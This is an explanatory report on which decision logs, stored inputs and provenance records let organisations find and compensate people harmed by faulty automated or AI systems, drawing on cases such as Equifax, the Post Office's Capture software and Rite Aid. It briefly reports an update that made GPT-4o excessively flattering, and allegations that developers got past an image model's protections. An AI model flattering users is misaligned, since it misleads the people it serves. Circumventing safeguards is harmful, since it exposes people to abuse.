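# Keeping records so that people harmed by AI systems can be found and compensated

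## What redress needs from records

Redress means correcting a wrong done to a person, which may involve reversing a decision, refunding money, paying compensation or apologising. Banks, employers, shops and public bodies now use software to make or steer decisions about large numbers of people, and some of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). A fault in such software can affect everyone whose case it processes, and often goes unnoticed for months or years. By then, any attempt to compensate people depends on the records the operator happened to make and keep before anyone knew they would matter.

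Most rules on AI aim to prevent harm. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that prevention will sometimes fail and that people then need a workable route to a remedy. They divide that route into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to take the complaint, collecting evidence, and responding to the decision. Records matter most for starting the process and collecting evidence, because people can't start if they don't know that a system harmed them, and the proof they would need is usually on someone else's computers.

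For three weeks in March and April 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores. The cause was a programming mistake, not machine learning. Some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) found that the error had put Equifax in breach of credit reporting law, which Equifax neither admitted nor denied. In August 2026, more than four years after the error, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about four million people, according to the law firm Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The settlement covers people whose scores or related data were altered by the error and sent to third parties between 17 March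 and 8 April 2022. Defining the group this way requires records of which scores were sent, when, and about whom.

### The five questions

Anyone who wants to compensate the people behind such a fault has to answer five questions:

1. Who was exposed to the system?
2. Which version of it handled their case?
3. What would have happened without the fault?
4. What did the person lose?
5. How can anyone reach them now?

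One missing answer can be enough to stop redress, or to leave it covering only part of the people it should.

The British Post Office had no list of the people exposed to Capture, a program it supplied to some branches in the 1990s to help postmasters balance their accounts. Capture was ordinary accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt welfare debts also came from simple arithmetic, but the record-keeping problem is the same for a machine-learning model. Postmasters had to cover shortfalls in their accounts with their own money, and investigators later found a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created some of those shortfalls. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Independent Investigation into the Capture Accounting Software* explains that the investigators could not establish how many postmasters had used the program or which ones. They could only estimate that at most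 13.5% of branches had used it. The government therefore had to ask victims, or the families of those who had died, to come forward. The UK Government's *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that it had received 279 complete applications and settled 81 of them by the end of that month, but the share of victims who have applied is unknown.

Even when we know that someone used Capture, we may not know which version they used. The investigators found references to 19 versions released between 1992 and 1999. They could not obtain and test them all, so they could not say that every version was faulty. A postmaster who used an untested version, or who does not know which version they used, cannot show that it was faulty.

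In the Equifax case, the difficulty is establishing what would have happened without the error. Scores can be recalculated, and Kiplinger reports that, according to Equifax, fewer than 300,000 people had their scores change by 25 points or more. But whether an applicant would have got the loan, or a lower rate, depends on the rules and files of each lender that received the score. The settlement avoids this problem by dividing what remains of the fund, after fees and costs, pro rata among those who submit a valid claim form.

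Establishing how much a person lost can take longer than establishing that they were wronged. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used an algorithm from 2012 to pick out students who might be wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. Officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. DUO is now calculating each student's refund individually, and its letter to the students warned that this might take several years, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*. Of the 61 million euros in the budget, 14 million is for running the operation. About 12,000 of the students whom inspectors visited get a flat 500 euros instead, which requires no individual calculation.

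Compensating people also requires finding them. Without telling shoppers, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to compare them with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2023), alleged in a court complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or expelled people because of them. Each alert paired a live picture of the shopper with a watchlist entry. If the match was false, any name on the entry belonged to somebody else, so the alert did not include the shopper's name or address, even if it proved that they had been wronged.

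### Decision logs, input retention and provenance records

Three kinds of record do most of the work of answering these questions.

A decision log is a record of one use of an AI system, made at the time. It includes when the system was used, the person it was used on, the version and the result. The log therefore shows who was exposed to which version, and it helps in contacting them if the entry links to a customer or case file.

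Input retention means keeping the data the system received, as it stood when the system made its decision. An applicant's credit file, for example, changes from month to month, so a lender that fetches it again a year later gets different data and perhaps a different answer. To find out what a correct system would have decided, someone has to run it on the original inputs.

A provenance record shows where a model, a dataset or a piece of generated content came from and what was done to it. Investigators need it to interpret the version labels in a decision log. If a batch of training data turns out to be faulty, they can use the provenance record to find which versions of the model used that batch.

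None of the three contains much evidence of what a person lost. Most of that evidence is elsewhere, for example in the contract for the more expensive loan that the applicant took out after a refusal.

The engineering logs that organisations already keep are not enough for redress, because they are meant to help engineers keep a service running. They record crashes, response times and server load, and engineers often keep only a sample of them or delete them after a few weeks. If a system wrongly refuses an applicant but delivers the refusal on time, the log records a successful request.

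Design documentation describes what a system is for, how its makers built it and how they tested it, usually once per version, but it contains nothing about any individual. For example, the investigators of Capture found 46 bugs described in old newsletters and circulars about the program. They picked five to test and reproduced three, each of which could cause errors in a branch's accounts. They had decent evidence that the software could go wrong, but no record connecting any of those bugs to a particular postmaster's shortfall.

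Keeping a lot of data does not protect people if it is the wrong data. According to the FTC, Rite Aid generally kept its watchlist photographs indefinitely, but its first system could not record what happened after an alert. The second could, but staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The photographs were often of low quality, and as of July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name.

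### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The records are also rarely all in one place. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers, which are officially defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds a model and uses it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

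When the provider and deployer are separate, the provider tends to know what changed between versions and the deployer tends to know the customers, so neither can do a full search alone.

An affected person is someone the system made a decision about or harmed through its output, whether or not they used the system. One example is a shopper whom Rite Aid's cameras wrongly flagged as a thief. The Act mentions affected persons in its definition of AI literacy, but its list of definitions doesn't include the term. It defines the "recall" of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A recall in that sense doesn't require anyone to look for the people the system harmed.

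### Why diffuse harm is hard to put right

Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people, each of whom may lose little or not know the cause. Most systems of redress start with a complaint, but people who suffer diffuse harm often never make one. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018, from an academic paper, as Pi and Proctor recount. They also describe iTutorGroup's hiring software, which rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. A single rejection looks like bad luck, and only someone who could see all the rejections together could see the pattern. Lawyers who sued Equifax in 2022 likewise believed that some of the people affected did not know what had happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022).

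People who do find out they were harmed may have too little at stake to act. If all four million people in the Equifax settlement claimed equal shares, each would get $25 before lawyers' fees, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The average also obscures larger losses, since a few people may have lost a mortgage over a wrong credit score. Chatham House, a British policy institute, observes that remedies built on individual complaints work better for serious harm to a few people than for harm to many.

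Uber's drivers, by contrast, could hardly fail to notice the harm. The company's software automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and suspended drivers immediately lost that income. A human rights group collected and submitted complaints from 171 French drivers, which led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber almost 825 million euros, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. However, the fine does not compensate the drivers, Uber has appealed, and the authority announced it only in October 2026, for events between 2018 and 2022.

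The remaining difficulty is that the party that caused the harm holds the evidence. Rana (2026) describes in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* how the affected person sees an outcome while the company controls the records needed to understand it. Teachers in Houston faced this problem when their school district used a private company's algorithm to decide whose performance was poor enough for dismissal. The company treated its method as a trade secret. According to Chatham House, a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check or reproduce their scores, and the district dropped the system after a settlement.

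A company that holds the evidence may also be slow to search it, or may search it and miss people. At the US bank Wells Fargo, a calculation error that began in 2010 overstated the legal fees of customers facing foreclosure. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank wrongly refused 870 of them a change to their loan terms and that about 545 lost their homes, up from the bank's previous count of 400. Each family's loss was enormous, but they could not have learned of the error from the refusal alone, and they had little chance of checking either count. The CFPB later found that Wells Fargo had improperly denied thousands of loan modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before dealing with it.

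### An invented lender

Real cases rarely have complete figures, so the example below uses an invented lender, with round numbers to simplify the arithmetic.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Applications per year | 240,000 |
| Time the faulty model version ran | 6 months |
| Applications it handled | 120,000 |
| Applications it refused | 36,000 |
| Refusals that a correct version would have approved | 4,500 |
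| Average loss per wrongly refused applicant | 2,000 euros |
| Total loss | 9 million euros |
| Time from the start of the fault to its discovery | 14 months |

Of the 36,000 refusals, 4,500 were wrong, or one in eight. Every applicant got the same answer, so those wrongly refused could not tell from it that their cases were different, and the lender did not know either.

Suppose the lender still has a list of everyone it refused but has not kept the inputs, so it cannot identify the 4,500. Paying 2,000 euros to all 36,000 would cost 72 million euros, eight times the real loss. Splitting the correct total of 9 million among them would give each person 250 euros. Seven out of eight people would then receive money they were not owed, while the 4,500 would each receive only an eighth of the average loss.

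The faulty version stopped running eight months before anyone discovered the problem, so every record the lender needs is between eight and 14 months old when the search begins. The wrongly refused applicants never became borrowers, so unless they had other business with the lender, its only address for them is the one on the application form. Some of them will have moved since applying.

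## What to record for each decision

To find its 4,500 wrongly refused applicants, the invented lender needs a record of each application that it can still use to answer the five questions more than a year later. Its software already handles most of the necessary data at the time of the decision. The difficult part is saving this data together in a form that does not change afterwards.

Researchers have proposed such records for about a decade. Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that an organisation should commit cryptographically to its decision rule in advance, so that it could later prove it had applied the same rule to everyone. The same year, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2021 Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued for "reviewability",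 which extends record-keeping to how an organisation commissions and builds a system and to what happens after each decision.

These designs are mainly meant to hold organisations to account, and a record can do that without helping much with compensation. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. None covered the model, the business rules, the links between systems and the human oversight together. The paper's own format covers all four, but as published it has no field for the person the decision was about.

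### The fields

A decision reference is a unique number for one decision. The lender should record it and give it to the applicant, for example on the refusal letter. Without it, the lender may struggle to establish who was exposed to a fault, because one person can apply more than once and two people can share a name. If the lender has lost touch with an applicant who has moved house, the applicant can respond to a public notice about the fault by quoting the number, which the lender can use to find the record.

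The time of the decision also helps establish who was exposed. The Equifax settlement, for example, covers only scores sent between two dates.

The time of a decision doesn't reliably show which version made it, however, because companies often release a new version to a small share of cases first. Two people who apply in the same minute can get different versions. The record needs to include the version and its settings, such as the approval threshold and the business rules. Without them the lender can't tell which version handled a case, as happened with Capture. Solozobov's format has a field for a hash of the settings, which is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash shows whether two decisions used the same settings, but the lender also has to keep the settings, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

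The score and the threshold show how close the case was, which helps in working out what would have happened without the fault. They are most valuable if the lender has lost the inputs. Suppose the fault lowered scores by at most 30 points, and 9,000 of the 36,000 refusals were within 30 points of the threshold. All 4,500 wrong refusals must be among those 9,000. Paying 2,000 euros for each of the 9,000 would cost 18 million euros, which is twice the real loss but much less than the 72 million it would cost to pay for all 36,000 refusals.

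If a person reviewed the case, the record should include who they were, what they saw, what the system recommended, what they decided and how long they took. These details also help establish what would have happened without the fault, because a reviewer with independent reasons for refusing might have refused anyway. Solozobov's format requires the reviewer's identity and reasons only if the reviewer overrode the system or made the decision personally. If the reviewer agreed with the system, the required fields look the same as if nobody had reviewed the case.

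The record needs to include the action that followed, such as a letter, a frozen account, a debt notice or a visit from a security guard. The person's loss comes from that action rather than from the score, so nobody can establish the loss without a record of the action. Where Rite Aid's staff recorded no outcome, for example, the records don't show whether anyone searched the shopper or threw them out. Some facts, such as the result of an appeal, only become known later. Solozobov recommends adding these as new entries linked to the original, which stays unchanged.

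The last field is a link to the person's contact details, usually a customer or case number. Without it, the lender can't reach the people it has identified. The link is useful only while those details exist, so the lender has to make sure its routine clean-up of unsuccessful applications doesn't delete them before they're needed.

Solozobov's format has three levels of detail, and the organisation chooses between them according to the risk of the decision and the volume of cases. At the lightest level, the compulsory fields include the result and the time but not the model or the inputs. Recording less for decisions that seem minor is a sensible way to save money, but it puts redress at risk because diffuse harm often comes from large numbers of such decisions.

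Standards bodies are also working on logging. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers error codes, retry attempts, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, and does not prescribe a format. A user identifier may not help the affected person, since the user of a lending system, for example, is often a bank employee. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) notes that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final in June 2026.

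### Keeping the inputs as the model received them

The inputs are every value the model used for one case, including any default the software filled in for missing data. Without them, the invented lender could not tell the 4,500 wrong refusals from the other 31,500.

The log should contain the data used in the decision, not just a pointer to it such as a customer number, because the live database keeps changing. Suppose an applicant owed 3,100 euros when the lender correctly refused them, and had paid it off by the following spring. A replay on the live data would leave out the debt and might approve the applicant, in which case the lender would wrongly count them as a victim. Another applicant, wrongly refused on the same day, may have lost their job since then. The replay would refuse them again, and the lender would miss them.

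The fault may also be gone from the live data. A lender that received a wrong score from Equifax in March 2022 and requested the score again that summer would presumably have received a correct one, with no sign of the earlier error.

The safest record includes the data both as it arrived and as the model received it. Software usually converts raw data into the values a model uses, for example by calculating the age of a debt from today's date. If that calculation is wrong, rerunning the decision from the converted values will repeat the mistake. Keeping only the raw data avoids this problem but leaves no record of the values the model used.

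A hash can't replace the data it was made from. Solozobov recommends storing personal inputs as hashes by default, to comply with EU data protection law. A lender can use a hash to check that a copy of the data is genuine, but can't recover the data from it. Nearly every input to a credit decision is personal, so a lender that followed this advice and kept no other copy couldn't replay its decisions.

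The log can refer to a stored copy of the data instead of containing it, provided that nobody can edit the copy and that separate controls limit who may read it. A pointer to a database is also enough if the database keeps every earlier version of each entry for as long as the log is kept and can return the version from the day of the decision.

### A complete record

The invented lender's record for one refused applicant might look like this.

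| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision reference | 2025-0512-004417, also printed on the refusal letter |
| Time | 12 May 2025, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Model version | Credit model 4.2, with the hash of the model file |
| Settings | Rule set 31: approve at 580 or above, send 560 to 579 to a reviewer, refuse below 560 |
| Loan requested | 8,000 euros over 48 months; the price list in force gives a rate of 7% |
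| Inputs as they arrived | Stored copies of the application form and of the credit report fetched at 14:07:28 |
| Inputs as the model received them | Monthly income 2,450 euros; rent 820 euros; other debt 3,100 euros; 26 months in current job; age of oldest account missing, default of 24 months used |
| Score and threshold | 571; 580 needed |
| System's recommendation | Refer to reviewer, with a suggestion to refuse |
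| Human reviewer | Reviewer 118 saw the score and the three main reasons for it, and confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds without comment |
| Action that followed | Refusal letter sent by email on 13 May 2025; no smaller loan offered |
| Contact link | Applicant file 88213 |

With this record, the lender can run the corrected model on the stored inputs. If the model returns a score of 594, the loan would have been approved automatically.

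The lender can also use the record to start estimating the applicant's loss. If the applicant borrowed the same sum elsewhere at 15% instead of 7%, they would pay about 1,490 euros more in interest over the four years.

Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping these records. At 100 kilobytes per record, a year's 240,000 applications take up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

### Chatbots and agents

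Chatbots and agents are harder to record because one outcome can come from dozens of steps. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching documents, querying a database or sending an email. Suppose the lender hands its applications to an agent that reads the form, looks up the lending policy, fetches a credit report and asks a second model to check the payslips. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to a wrong refusal, so the lender needs an entry for every step, with the decision reference in each. With a chatbot, there may be no formal decision, only bad advice that a customer followed, so the log should include the full text of the answer.

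A log can include an action but lack the details needed to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows that an agent queried a database, but not the query or the data that came back. The paper also describes an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, it looks the same as if the agent had succeeded on the first attempt. The paper reports that existing tools often leave out retries and approvals.

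They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if the lender requires human approval before every refusal but doesn't log approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone approved a particular applicant's refusal.

Default settings can easily leave such gaps in logs. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. As of April 2026, the default in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* was not to record a model's instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are sensitive and often large. The details passed to a tool and the result it returned were optional, as was the list of documents that a search retrieved. That list needed only an identifier and a relevance score for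 each document. If someone edits a document afterwards, its identifier leads to the wrong text, the same problem as with a pointer to a live database. For large or sensitive data in production, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and logging a reference to it. That would be enough for redress if the stored content lasts as long as the log.

Experts disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning, which is the text that many models write while working out what to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging format for agents, also covers reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another format, deliberately leaves it out, on the grounds that reasoning text varies between models and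 versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. For redress, the case for logging reasoning seems weaker than for logging actions and data. Reasoning might help explain why an agent refused somebody, but it isn't needed to answer any of the five questions.

*Agent Flight Recorder* has a useful field, missing from many formats, for the prompt that a human approver saw. An approver who saw only "Proceed?" reviewed much less than one who saw the applicant's file.

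One run may involve several organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The affected person, such as an applicant, may be none of these, so a log that traces every action to the right user can still omit that person. When one agent passes work to another, *Agent Flight Recorder* links the new entry to the entry in the first agent's log. Under the Singapore document, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

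Detailed logging need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks and logs each tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Reconstructing events without logs works far less well. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method attributed only 22 to 24% of the text correctly. It also can't help an organisation that didn't set it up before the agents started writing.

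### Mahale's traceability specification

A lender with a simple scoring model can correct a fault and run the model again to see what would have happened without it. This is harder with an agent, because correcting one step may change what every later step does. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets out what a provider would have to record to make the same comparison for an agent. Its 12 requirements are grouped into cumulative levels.

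| Level | What the record makes possible | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole, using its documentation and whatever events the provider chose to log | None beyond the EU AI Act |
| L1 | Reconstructing the steps behind one decision, in order | R1 to R4 |
| L2 | Re-running one step with a different action while the rest of the run keeps its original randomness | R5 to R9 |
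| L3 | Attributing the outcome to a step in a way that stands up to a hostile reading | R10 to R12 |

L1 requires a record of the order and type of the steps, each step's inputs and outputs, and the rule that turned the result into a decision. Most existing logging tools already meet this level, according to Mahale. L1 also requires that the final rule not involve a model, which is a problem for chatbots whose answer is itself the outcome.

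The step from L1 to L2 matters most. At L1, the lender can see that the agent retrieved an outdated lending policy and then refused the applicant, but it can't tell whether the agent would have approved them with the right policy. To find out, it needs L2 records, which let it re-run the agent from that step with the right policy and everything else unchanged. These records include a copy of any outside data as it was when the tools read it, and details of the software and hardware that ran the model. They also label each tool as safe or unsafe to run again, so that a replay doesn't send a second payment.

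L2 also requires a record of the randomness. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, using numbers from a generator. R5 requires each random number to depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number, so that a replay can use the same numbers. If the numbers depend on the order of the calls instead, changing one step can change the numbers for all later steps. R5 costs nothing if engineers include it when they design the system, but they can't add it afterwards. The most expensive requirement is R6, which requires keeping the probabilities from which the model chose each word. Without R6, attribution is still possible but less precise.

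Mahale uses a small artificial example to show why the randomness matters. An agent takes four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1:

- The opening step is inert, meaning that it has no influence on the outcome.
- The retrieval produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- The idle step is also inert.
- The execution copies the retrieval 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and execution values. In the run Mahale examines, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

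What Mahale calls the marginal total effect can be the same for a decisive step and a step that does nothing. To measure it, you re-run a step many times, let all the later steps run again with fresh randomness, and compare the average outcome with the original. Re-running the retrieval, which is the decisive step here, gives an average outcome of 0.5, so its effect is −0.5. Re-running the inert opening step also re-runs the retrieval, so it gives the same average and the same effect. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of this example.

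If the later steps reuse their original randomness, re-running the opening step has zero effect, while the retrieval still has an effect of −0.5. This measure is called the common-random-numbers total effect. The table also includes the direct effect, which is measured with all later steps kept exactly as they were.

| Step | Influence on the outcome | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness | Direct effect |
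|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Idle | None | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | Carries out the result | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Even the better measure can be zero for a step that affected the outcome. In about one run in ten, the execution reverses the retrieval, and the two halves of the outcome cancel out. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval produced, so the retrieval's measured effect is zero, even though its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. A step that always produces the same action also gets a zero, because re-running it never changes anything. So a zero isn't enough for a company to show that its component was harmless.

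Reasonable methods can also disagree about which step caused an outcome. Mahale compared the common-random-numbers measure with a rule for finding the point where the outcome became settled, which Jaineet Shah proposed earlier in 2026. Over 60 runs of the example, Shah's rule always picked the execution step, while Mahale's measure picked the retrieval step 52 times. If different companies had supplied the two components, the choice of method could determine which company looked responsible.

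No provider has tried to comply with the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning rather than measuring them. The formulas work on small artificial examples, but Mahale had no access to a live regulated system to test them on. A record that meets every requirement would make attribution possible but would not guarantee that it is accurate. L2 may also be more than the lender needs for many look-backs. If the lender only wants to know whether a corrected agent would have approved the applicant, it can rerun the whole agent from the start, which depends more on the stored inputs and outside data than on the randomness.

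### Why a replay can give a different answer

Running a language model again on the same input may not give the same output, even without deliberate randomness. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

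In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City".

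The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. The answer a person gets therefore depends partly on how busy the server was, which a decision log wouldn't normally include.

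The researchers then replaced parts of the serving software, which runs the model and handles requests, so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The change slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the change, and 42 after the researchers improved one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another system for serving models, adopted the same approach.

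This doesn't fully solve the problem for redress, because results can still change with a different graphics chip or software version. Mahale concludes that a replay is valid only on the same hardware and software. An organisation that discovers a fault 14 months later may have replaced both. If it rents the model over the internet, it may never have known which hardware and software the provider used.

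An ordinary credit-scoring model has much less of this problem because it calculates one number instead of generating a long text in which each choice depends on earlier ones. Rounding might change a score very slightly, but this would matter only for applicants right at the threshold.

### When exact replay is impossible

If the organisation can't reproduce a run exactly, it should at least keep everything the run produced or retrieved: the full text of each answer, the intermediate results, what each tool returned, and the retrieved documents as they read at the time. Exact replay would let it regenerate much of this from the inputs, but otherwise the original output exists only if someone saved it. A customer who followed a chatbot's bad advice has no other proof of what it told them.

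The organisation can still estimate what would have happened without the fault by running the corrected system many times on the stored inputs. It also needs to run the faulty version many times to see how much the results vary from run to run. Mahale applies the same principle to attribution, where nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged system.

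Suppose the invented lender does this for two applicants whom its agent refused, running each version 100 times per applicant. For the first applicant, the faulty version refuses 97 times and the corrected version 12 times, so the fault very probably caused the refusal. For the second, the figures are 55 and 49. A gap that small could easily be chance, and either version refuses this applicant about half the time.

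This comparison requires a working copy of the faulty version, which engineers usually want to delete once they have fixed the problem. The lender should keep that copy, and the software needed to run it, until it has finished compensating people. If the model belongs to an outside provider, the lender needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the old version available. Without the old version, the lender can only compare the corrected system's results with the single answer it saved, and it can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

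## Tracing a fault through models, data and generated content

The invented lender can start looking for wrongly refused applicants once it knows its system was faulty. But companies often buy parts of their systems from others, and may not hear about a fault in a part they didn't build. Provenance records can show which systems contained the faulty part and between which dates. This history is known as lineage. Provenance records can also help people harmed by a tool they never used, such as a woman whose photo a stranger turned into a sexual image.

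### A fault that passes through three companies

Suppose the lender reads payslips with a vendor's software, which is built on a separate developer's language model. The vendor has 60 lenders as customers. On 3 March the developer releases an update that sometimes causes the software to read weekly wages as monthly ones, so some applicants appear to earn less than a quarter of their real income. The developer releases a corrected version on 30 June.

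| Company | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What changed in the update, when, and which business customers used it | What those customers built with it, and who bought that |
| Software vendor | Which model each release of its software used, and which lenders had that release | What changed inside the model, and usually who the applicants were |
| Lender | Who applied, when, and which release read their payslip | Which model the release used |

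To reach the applicants, a warning has to pass from the developer to the vendor and then to each lender. The developer and the vendor can pass it on only if they know who received which version.

Each lender also needs its own dates. Suppose this lender installed the vendor's faulty release on 2 April and didn't replace it until 1 September. If it searched only between the developer's dates, 3 March and 30 June, it would miss about 40,000 applications from July and August. It would also search a month of applications that the fault didn't affect.

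### Where the chain breaks

The vendor in this example chose when to adopt the update. With a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can make that choice for everyone. Developers often sell access under a general name that always leads to the newest version, but also offer dated versions that stay the same. Choosing a dated version is called pinning. If the vendor hadn't pinned its model, the update would have reached all 60 lenders on 3 March, and the model's name in the logs would not have changed.

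Similarly, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model excessively flattering. The model was called GPT-4o throughout.

Pinning helps, but developers eventually retire dated versions, and they can change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without renaming it. An easy precaution is to log the version name returned with each answer as well as the one requested. OpenAI's programming interface, for example, has returned the dated version even when the customer asked for the general name.

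An AI bill of materials is a list of the models, datasets and software libraries in a product, with their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. If the vendor supplied such a list with each release, the lender could quickly check whether it had used the faulty model. It would still need the release number in its decision log to find the affected applicants. If the vendor's list gives only the general name of a hosted model, the list, like the logs, doesn't identify the version.

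Under the EU AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, will have to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had clearly ruled out that use. For credit scoring, these rules apply from 2 December 2027. They don't specifically require a list of which customer received which version, so a lender that wants such a list and prompt warning of faults should ask for both in its contract.

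Open-weight models are harder to trace because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer has no complete list of users to warn and can't switch off their copies. A hash of the model file identifies exact copies, but it changes as soon as someone trains the model further.

Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion, is a defendant in a class action over sexual images of children. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is also a defendant, as Huo (2026) reports in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material and released it without adequate safeguards, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). They also say that other developers could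 bypass the model's protections, and that a range of modified apps followed.

Faults in data can spread in the same way. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to images, included more than 1,000 links to confirmed child sexual abuse material. Developers had used parts of the list to train versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel could investigate because the list was public. Its publisher released a cleaned list the following year, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

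A model's own output can also become training data. A proposed class action alleges that xAI further trained its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, xAI would need both to delete an image from X and to have a record of which later versions of Grok it had trained on that image.

### Tracing content to its source

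People harmed by deepfakes or false statements often do not appear in any user log. Three kinds of record can connect the content to its source.

| Record | What it can prove | How it gets lost | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed content credential | Whose software signed the file, and that the content hasn't changed since | Someone takes a screenshot, or a website strips the credential on upload | The tool |
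| Watermark | That a particular company's tool probably made the content | Someone edits it heavily, paraphrases it or passes it through another model | Usually only the tool |
| Provider's index of past outputs | That the provider's system made the content, when, and for which account | The provider deletes the entry, or edits stop the content from matching it | The tool and the account, and sometimes the victim |

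The main standard for content credentials is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. When a tool makes an image, it attaches a statement of how it made the image and a hash of the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using the signer's public certificate. If somebody edits the image without adding a new credential, the hash no longer matches. A valid signature doesn't prove that the image shows a real event. Many files never had a credential, so nothing can be concluded from a missing signature.

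A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's colours or a slight bias in a model's choice of words. It can survive a screenshot, but detectors give a probability and are sometimes wrong.

To build an index, the provider stores a fingerprint of each output with the time and the account. Unlike a hash, this kind of fingerprint changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses an image, so the provider can often recognise an altered copy.

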